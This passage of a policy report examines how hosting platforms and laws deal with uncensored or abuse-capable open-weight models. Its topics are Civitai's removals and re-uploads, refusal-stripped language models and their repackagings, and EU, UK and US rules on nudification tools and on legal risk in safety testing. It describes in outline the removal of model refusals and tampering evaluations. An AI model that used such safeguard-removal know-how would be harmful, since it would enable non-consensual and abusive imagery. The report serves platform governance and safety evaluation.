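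The same limitation affects text models. Alder-Vet, the veterinary college's model, might refuse nearly all harmful requests and the hobbyist's uncensored model almost none, yet both would have the same ceiling. The ceiling helps a developer decide whether to release Alder, but a moderator deciding on one upload needs to know what that upload does now. A behavioural test is cheaper and more relevant for that purpose.

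Testers could combine the base-model search with a quick check for added knowledge, giving each derivative the same multiple-choice questions as its base model. A derivative will normally answer these whether or not it has refusals, and removing refusals hardly changes the score. One that scored, say, five points higher than its base would therefore probably have learned something new, and testers could give it its own tampering evaluation. The check would miss new practical skills that multiple-choice questions don't measure, and image models would need a different version. Testers would also need to know which base model each derivative came from.

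## Whether removing models reduces their availability

A platform can take down a model that breaks its rules, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can upload it again, so removal may do little to limit who can get it. The best-documented test of this is Civitai's May 2025 ban on models made to depict real people.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted these models a few months before the ban by collecting every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. The count relies on uploaders to tag their models correctly, but Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found a similar number using a different label. In January 2025, 33,804 adapters on Civitai, about 15% of all adapters on the site, had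 a "person of interest" flag.

Hawkins and colleagues also report that 96% of deepfake models target women, based on a smaller set that they labelled by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two families of image generators, excluded those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and the researchers judged that person's gender from the name. Most of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models depicted actresses or musicians, but one model on Civitai depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

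Civitai attributed its ban on content depicting real people partly to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Payment processors had also been pressing the company to change its policies. In its announcement of the Hawkins study, *dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute expected Civitai to remove all 35,000 models the study covered.

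Civitai eventually deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media, which obtained a list of them from Wagner and Cetinic. Continued uploading probably explains much of the increase, since users added almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

Users began organising to save copies earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its policy would change, and Civitai then gave uploaders a short notice period before it removed anything. Such notice is fair to uploaders who want to keep their own work, but it also helps anyone who wants to keep the models in circulation.

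The copies on Hugging Face had generic names that identified nobody. A user, a moderator or even the actress herself would not find the model of her by searching the platform for her name. Hash matching could have caught any unchanged copies if Civitai had shared a list of the files it deleted.

Hugging Face would still have had to decide whether the copies broke its rules, and outside readers of its policy disagree about that. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents, while 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids models of real people.

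Wagner and Cetinic conclude from the re-uploads that harmful models can migrate rather than disappear. The 5,000 re-uploaded models clearly did, but they are only about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. Nobody knows how many of the rest are still available, because 404 Media may have missed some copies and users may have put others elsewhere. People who save models probably start with the popular ones, so the re-uploaded tenth could account for much more than a tenth of the downloads.

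### Copies across image-model platforms

Copying between platforms is common even without a ban. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight platforms for image generators advertised for a purpose that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. They used 99 search terms, had GPT-5 classify the results, and found 23,947 models, counting versions and copies separately. People who checked 500 of the classifications agreed with 90% of them.

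The category is broad. About 76% of the models were for sexual content and 38% for infringing intellectual property, with some models in both groups, while only 935 were for depicting real people.

About 41% of the models were copies that one platform had made of models hosted on another, often to expand its own catalogue. The original platforms had banned about 12% of the models, or roughly 2,900, but an archive site with no published content policy still listed them. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files behind the archive's listings to 942 Hugging Face repositories, about 80% of which had an empty model card or none. Only 424 accounts had uploaded these files, so Hugging Face could have removed much of this material by acting on a few hundred accounts.

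Wang and colleagues also examined an earlier change at Civitai, which tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. Nearly four-fifths of the harmful models that the archive added that month came from Civitai the next day. The researchers suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform. But a surge on a single day looks more like bulk copying by a few people than thousands of separate decisions.

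The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. However, the researchers collected data until May 2026, and their counts probably leave out models that Civitai had deleted by then. If so, the figures include only the uploads from each month that were still on the site, and they cannot show how many Civitai removed or establish that the new rules had no effect.

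### Uncensored language models and their repackagings

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the 10a Labs study whose keyword search an earlier section described. It covers Hugging Face repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates into the groups below.

| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Originals, whose makers deliberately removed a model's safeguards | 3,471 |
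| Compressed repackagings of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Harmful datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

No human checked GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The study also counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights.

Each original has about 2.4 repackagings on average, but they are unevenly spread. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 repackagings of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Many other originals may have none, and removing one of those would remove the model from the platform.

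The people who produce originals are mostly different from those who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, but three of them made 52% of the repackagings, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes requests from users, who have opened about 3,000 discussions to ask for models.

Producing originals became much easier in November 2025, when a new tool automated the removal of refusals. This had previously required some knowledge of a model's internal workings. Accounts published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the change and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

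The tool accounts for only part of this growth. Its users made 54% of the new originals in early 2026. Out of a total of 338 a month, the other 46% would be about 155, which is still well above the old average.

Faster production makes removals less effective even if nobody keeps a copy. If Hugging Face had taken down 100 originals a month, it would have removed more than producers were adding before the tool appeared, but less than a third of the new supply afterwards.

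### Acting on originals or on repackagers

10a Labs argues that removing original models does little to reduce availability. In the Alder example, Hugging Face could take down the hobbyist's merged model, but the compressed copies from the third account would still work. Users may prefer those copies because they run on ordinary computers.

One of the three largest repackaging accounts, with 936 published repackagings, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that copies of these repackagings persist elsewhere, but it does not say how many it found or where, so this is weak evidence that removals fail to reduce availability.

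The number of copies also matters less if they are all on one platform. Hugging Face could remove a model along with every repackaged copy that it can trace through lineage. It cannot remove copies on other platforms, such as Ollama, or on people's own machines.

The same study gives a reason to act on repackagers instead. The three largest had published about 4,200 repackagings, over a third of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted. Removing every original would take down fewer repositories and involve more than 1,000 accounts, most of which had published a single model.

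Closing the three accounts would also remove many models that are not uncensored. One of the accounts belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, and uncensored ones are a small and incidental part of that work. Hugging Face could remove only the uncensored conversions, but it would need a rule against uncensored models, which it does not have.

Other accounts might also take over, since much of the conversion is automated and the original models would still be available. When the account with 936 repackagings disappeared, a researcher could have checked whether other accounts replaced them, and how quickly, but 10a Labs had already finished collecting data.

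### The argument from friction

People who favour removals argue that even if copies survive, each extra step between a user and a model reduces the number who get it, because most users take what is easy to find. Suppose 1,000 people a month download an adapter for undressing people in images because it appears near the top of a platform's search results. The platform removes it, and a copy survives under a meaningless name where only 100 people a month find it. Downloads have fallen by 90%, but researchers who checked only whether the model still existed would count the removal as a failure.

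On this view, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) is right that distribution platforms are mainly responsible for how accessible a model is, even though developers are responsible for creating it. 404 Media likewise expected Civitai's ban to hamper the making of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily".

Software built on uncensored models provides some evidence that friction limits their use. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Developers started about 30 projects a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the new tool increased the supply of models. The faster growth coincided with improvements to Ollama, which lets a developer add a model with a single command. About 43% of the projects mention Ollama in their documentation, and 14% mention direct downloads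 from Hugging Face.

Use therefore seems to have followed ease of access more closely than the number of models. But the study has no comparison group, and developers may have been starting more AI projects of every kind in 2025.

After Civitai's ban, people looking for models seem to have asked each other for them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) records a brief spike in mentions of models and other resources on 4chan in July and August 2025, two months after the removal, and treats it as possible displacement from Civitai. Having to ask strangers for a model makes it harder to get, but only until someone answers.

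Making models harder to get also does less when people can get images without having a model. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual images of particular people. They identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos over 41 days in early 2026. The board relied on a small group of producers, the most prolific of whom had made 780. Such a producer has probably saved the models already and can supply images to hundreds of people who would never have found a model themselves.

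Users can also switch to a model that the platform still allows. A ban on models of particular people does not cover general-purpose video models, which can work from one ordinary photograph. About 56% of the items that Cui and colleagues found depicted people who were not celebrities, few of whom are likely to have an adapter made of them. When Hugging Face removed a cyberattack model in October 2026, it left up the same uploader's other uncensored version of the same base model.

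### Activity before and after a shutdown

To measure the effect of removing a model, a researcher would need to know how many people downloaded it and its copies before and after the removal, and ideally how much they misused them. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which measures activity on forums.

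On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. A week later, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites closed, saying that a service provider had cut it off. The researchers studied whether activity fell after these events on three other forums, 4chan and two that they do not name.

Deepfake activity might have risen or fallen that spring anyway, so they estimated what would have happened without the two events. For each deepfake section, they built a "synthetic control" from other pornographic sections of the same forum. The weekly effect is the gap between the two:

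gapₜ = Yₜ − Σ wⱼ Xⱼₜ

Here Yₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, Xⱼₜ is the number in comparison section j, and wⱼ is the weight of that section. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the researchers choose them so that the control follows the deepfake section closely before the events. Suppose two comparison sections have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and get 500 and 1,000 posts in one week. The control is then 700 posts, and if the deepfake section gets 900, the gap is 200.

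They then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had affected that section instead. They ranked the sections by how far each departed from its control, relative to how well the control had fitted before the events, with the largest relative departure first.

| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed forum A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
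| Unnamed forum B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Unnamed forum B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Unnamed forum B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

None of the five sections shows a clear fall, and three show a marked rise. The 4chan result is the least certain statistically, because a section would rank first out of ten by chance 10% of the time.

Some of the new activity may have come from users of the closed site, but probably not all of it. That site averaged about 134 posts a week over seven years (48,734 in total), and forum A alone gained more than five times that many a week. However, the closed site may have been busier than average towards the end.

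The study cannot establish Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's claim that the events caused the increases on forum B and 4chan. Activity on forum A began to rise in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. Civitai also tightened its rules in April and banned models of real people in May, so the study cannot separate the effect of that ban from the effects of everything else that happened that spring.

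Even a clean result would only partly show whether removing models makes them less available, because forum posts don't directly measure downloads. People could post more images even as fewer of them had the models, if a few producers posted more. The researchers also note mixed evidence from banned online communities. Some bans reduced activity on the original platform, while others were followed by sustained activity elsewhere.

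Existing download counts do not show whether many users have moved to the archive. Wang and colleagues report an average of about 23,000 downloads per harmful model on the archive, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai. But the archive mainly lists files stored on other sites, so its counts may come from those sites and include downloads from before a ban.

Hugging Face could measure more than outsiders can, because it knows how often users downloaded a model before its removal and could count later downloads of any copies it recognises. It would still miss copies on other sites and could not tell how many images someone made with a model they downloaded once.

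## What the law requires of platforms and permits testers to do

Hugging Face and Civitai have mostly removed models under their own rules, which they can change at any time. Several new laws also took effect in 2026, most of them about sexual images. None of the laws described here requires a platform to run every model it hosts or bans a text model merely because somebody removed its refusals.

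### A host's duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It covers any information that users store with a host, including a repository of weights and the code of a Space. Under the Act, an upload is illegal only if it breaks another European or national law, or relates to an activity that does.

A host must give people an electronic way to report illegal content, and must decide on each report promptly and without being arbitrary. It is not liable for illegal content that users store if it does not know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. A report gives the host that knowledge if a careful reader could tell that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A link to an adapter that promises sexual images of a named actress might be enough. A complaint that a general image editor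 can undress people probably would not be, because staff would have to test the editor and then interpret the law.

When a host removes an upload or ranks it lower, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons that includes the facts, the law or rule the upload broke, any use of automated tools, and the ways to appeal. Hugging Face does not have to give this statement to reporters, so its silence about the cyberattack model it removed in October does not mean it broke the Act.

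The Act rules out any general duty for hosts to monitor what users store. A platform also does not lose its exemption from liability merely by running its own checks in good faith. Hugging Face could therefore test models without becoming liable for all of them. But if a test revealed an illegal upload, the company would know about it and would have to act.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face a higher tier of duties once the Commission designates them as very large. They must assess the risks their service creates for society, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. Hugging Face was not designated as of the end of 2025. If it were, these duties would come closer than any in the lower tier to legally requiring it to examine its own catalogue.

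### The European ban on systems that make abusive images

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The first covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Council and the Parliament added both during negotiations; the Commission had not proposed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

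A provider (whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it by offering a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly makes the material without significant technical modification. A deployer, meaning a professional user, breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

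Many of the image-editing Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin examined seem to fit the second description, since most of the models they tested complied with a plain instruction and very few of the Spaces they audited checked outputs. The regulation covers AI systems of any kind, and a Space that uses a model is hard to describe as anything else. This counts against the argument, which Stan attributes to their study, that a ban on undressing apps will miss the point because the tools do not have to be apps.

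The provider of a Space would normally be its author. The ban covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but does not mention hosting someone else's system. Hugging Face's duty would therefore come mainly from the Digital Services Act. A Space that breaks the ban is probably illegal content, so a clear report about it should oblige the company to act.

It is less clear how far the ban applies to a repository of weights. Under the AI Act, a system has components that a model lacks, such as a user interface, and a file of weights alone may be only a model. Yet the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards. Their guidance on how a provider should respond to misuse also mentions open-source releases. Lawmakers evidently expected the ban to affect some open releases,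 and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to its prohibitions.

Under the recitals, safeguards must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. A filter on a server may meet this requirement, but one that comes with downloadable weights may not, since users can disable it. A developer who releases weights might therefore need to build a safeguard into the model itself, for example by leaving sexual images out of its training data.

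The ban does not cover images that sexualise a person who stays dressed, unless they show explicit activity. Some visitors to the decoy Spaces had asked for images of this kind.

### When a modified model makes its uploader a provider

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for many open-source releases. Anyone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

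A common approximation for the number of calculations in training is:

computing ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

If Alder's developer trained its eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning Alder on 100 million tokens of veterinary text would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, which is 1/50,000 of the amount that would make the college a provider. The hobbyist who merged two derivatives did no training.

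Almost every derivative on Hugging Face is probably far below this threshold. The threshold spares small uploaders from paperwork, but it has little to do with safety. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, so an uploader can remove every trained safeguard without acquiring any of these duties.

### The British offences

British law applies more directly to the tools. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, creates separate offences for nudification tools and for generators of child sexual abuse images.

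The ban on nudification tools has been in force since 29 June 2026. Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a "thing" for use in creating purported intimate images of a person can be imprisoned for up to three years. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, which seems broad enough to cover model weights, an adapter or a Space.

Under the British test, a court must ask whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied something for creating images without consent. An uploader could therefore delete an incriminating sentence from a model card and still be guilty. Hugging Face's rule on content "designed to" attack computer systems depends more on what uploaders declare. British law also provides a defence for anyone who proves that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of images without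 consent. The author of a general image editor with a good filter could presumably rely on this defence.

The second offence covers things made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, and it carries up to five years in prison. It applies to possession as well as supply, so it would cover someone who had only downloaded an adapter built for that purpose. It does not obviously cover a general-purpose image generator that could be misused in this way. The offence had not come into force by 25 August 2026. Under the Act's commencement section, ministers choose the date it starts in England and Wales.

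Both offences exempt an internet service that stores a user's upload without knowing what it is, if the service promptly removes the upload or disables access to it once it finds out. Like the Digital Services Act, this exemption gives a platform a strong reason to act on a clear report but no reason to search for such uploads itself.

Two other British rules concern only the images. Since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been an offence to create or request a purported intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. Since 29 June 2026, services that carry users' content have had to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person it shows, along with any copies they identify. A woman who found an adapter of herself on a platform could use this second rule against the sample pictures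 on its page, but to have the adapter removed, she would have to rely on the nudification offence and tell the platform what it was hosting.

### Federal and state law in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Civitai cited new regulations when it banned models of real people, but this Act requires platforms to remove images, not the models that make them.

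Section 230, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It gives Hugging Face a strong defence against most civil claims about repositories that users upload. It does not protect the uploaders, and it gives nobody immunity from federal criminal law.

Some states have gone further. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. An adapter that exists only for that purpose might qualify, but the words "sole intent" would exclude a general image editor. A California law that took effect on the same day extends civil liability to those who knowingly help others make sexual deepfakes. It can also apply to companies that keep supporting a deepfake pornography service after receiving evidence of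 what it does. That might include a platform that supplies the servers for a Space built to undress people in photos, although the platform would probably argue that Section 230 overrides the state law.

| Law | Repository of weights | Space | Who has the duty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, if another law makes it illegal | Same | Platform | 17 February 2024 |
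| EU ban on abusive systems | Unclear | Yes | Provider, professional user | 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for modified models | Yes, above the computing threshold | Not directly | Modifier | 2 August 2025 |
| UK nudification offence | Yes | Yes | Maker, supplier; platform once it knows | 29 June 2026 |
| UK child abuse image generator offence | Yes | Yes | Maker, supplier, possessor; platform once it knows | Not by 25 August 2026 |
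| UK 48-hour removal | Images only | Images only | Platform | 29 June 2026 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act removal | Images only | Images only | Platform | 19 May 2026 |
| Texas ban | Possibly, if it counts as a system | Yes, if that is its sole purpose | Developer, distributor | 1 January 2026 |

### Tests that would themselves be crimes

An evaluator normally tests whether a model will produce harmful content by asking for it. If the model produces child sexual abuse material, the test has created an image that is a crime to make or possess. According to the British government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, this liability prevents developers from running such tests, so people can remove images only after somebody has made and shared them. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, makes the same point about extreme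 pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). He writes that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", and that developers therefore cannot verify whether their safeguards work.

The European ban makes the problem more pressing. Under its recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider may therefore have to show that its system does not produce such images, even though the provider could be prosecuted for trying to produce them.

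The European Union's ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a defence for acting with a legitimate right, and a recital gives red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as an example. But a recital does not create a defence, so an evaluator in a country whose criminal law has none would still be at risk. A project that tested models in several countries would need legal advice in each.

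In the United States, federal law treats a sexually explicit computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from an image of a real child. At the end of 2025, the law had no general exception for safety testing.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act lets ministers create defences for people they authorise to test whether technology was built to make prohibited material or is capable of making it. The defences can cover making and possessing illegal images, possessing an image generator built for abuse, and creating or requesting intimate images of adults. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of examining what such generators can do to help prevent future crime.

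The power to set up this scheme took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody can be authorised under it until ministers make regulations, which may attach conditions and fees to each authorisation. Until then, testers have only the existing defences, such as acting to prevent or investigate crime, and would have to prove them after being charged. High fees or strict conditions could exclude small non-profits such as AI Forensics. But one authorised institute could test models for many platforms and publish only the results, much as supporters of a shared testing effort propose.

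Tampering evaluations would need particular care. An evaluator who trains an image model further to test whether it can be made to produce abuse images is adapting a generator, which the British offence describes. The authorisation scheme can cover that offence, but it does not list the separate offence of making or supplying nudification tools. An evaluator who altered a model to test it for NCII might therefore have to show that they took all reasonable steps against misuse.

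Ordinary tests for NCII involve less legal risk because the evaluator can choose the subject. Bouchaud and Semenzin used an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent adult, so they needed no one's consent. A picture of a consenting adult could also work. Neither approach works for child sexual abuse material, because a child cannot consent and inventing the child does not make the image lawful.

### Indirect tests

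An evaluator without authorisation can still gather evidence that does not require making the material. Names, tags and model cards sometimes reveal an adapter's purpose, and file hashes can identify copies of adapters that an authority has already examined. Training data may also suggest a risk before anybody generates an image. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that the data behind the first Stable Diffusion models contained child sexual abuse material and a large amount of pornography. However, many uploaders do not say what data they used.

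Another approach is to measure how people use a model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined ten popular families of open-weight video models by counting search results in ordinary and sexual online communities. It then compared each family's share of the two:

ratio = share of results in sexual communities / share of results in ordinary communities

One model family accounted for about 40% of the results in sexual Reddit communities and 16% in ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.5. On Civitai and an archive of its models, the family's shares were 62% and 41%, a ratio of 1.5. The researchers did not have to generate anything, but they had to assume that a model's popularity for sexual videos in general indicates its use for non-consensual ones. The method cannot assess new uploads, because nobody has discussed them yet.

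Evaluators can also test for a lawful ability that the harm depends on. If an image model cannot produce explicit pictures of fictional adults, it is unlikely to produce sexual images of children. But a model that can produce adult pornography cannot necessarily produce sexual images of children, so a platform that treated every such model as suspect would flag many lawful ones. The author of a Space with a filter could disconnect the image generator and record only which requests the filter blocks. This tests the filter but not the model, and writing the requests may still call for legal advice because some laws cover requests as well as images.

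These methods can help decide which models an authorised tester should examine first, but they cannot confirm that a safeguard works, which a developer needs to know before releasing the weights.

### What courts and regulators have yet to decide

As of early December 2026, the European ban has applied for only a few days and the British nudification offence for about five months. Courts have had little time to interpret either, and the hardest cases involve arrangements that are ordinary on hosting platforms.

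Spaces, for example, may not be fully covered by the legal protections for hosts. The European and British exemptions protect a host that stores what users provide, and Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that others provide. But when a visitor uses a Space, Hugging Face's server also runs the model and produces a new image. A court could see this as a technical service to the Space's author, or as something that goes beyond storage. The answer to Senator Hassan's question about who is responsible for a Space would depend on which view the court took.

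Adapters also make the European ban harder to apply. One account might upload a general image generator and another an adapter with a particular woman's likeness, which a user could download and combine in a few minutes. A court would have to decide whether either upload is an AI system, and whether loading the adapter is a significant technical modification. If it is, the generator's developer may have no duty to guard against such use. If the adapter's uploader is a hobbyist acting outside any commercial activity, the AI Act's market rules may not apply to them either.

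It is also unclear what a platform must know before it has to act. A description that promises sexual images of a real person leaves little doubt. But an automated test might show only that an image-editing model complied with 12 of 20 requests to undress an invented person, which could establish that the model lacks a safeguard but not that its author broke the law. If courts treated such a result as knowledge, a platform that tested its models would have a long list of uploads to remove or defend, while one that never tested would have none.
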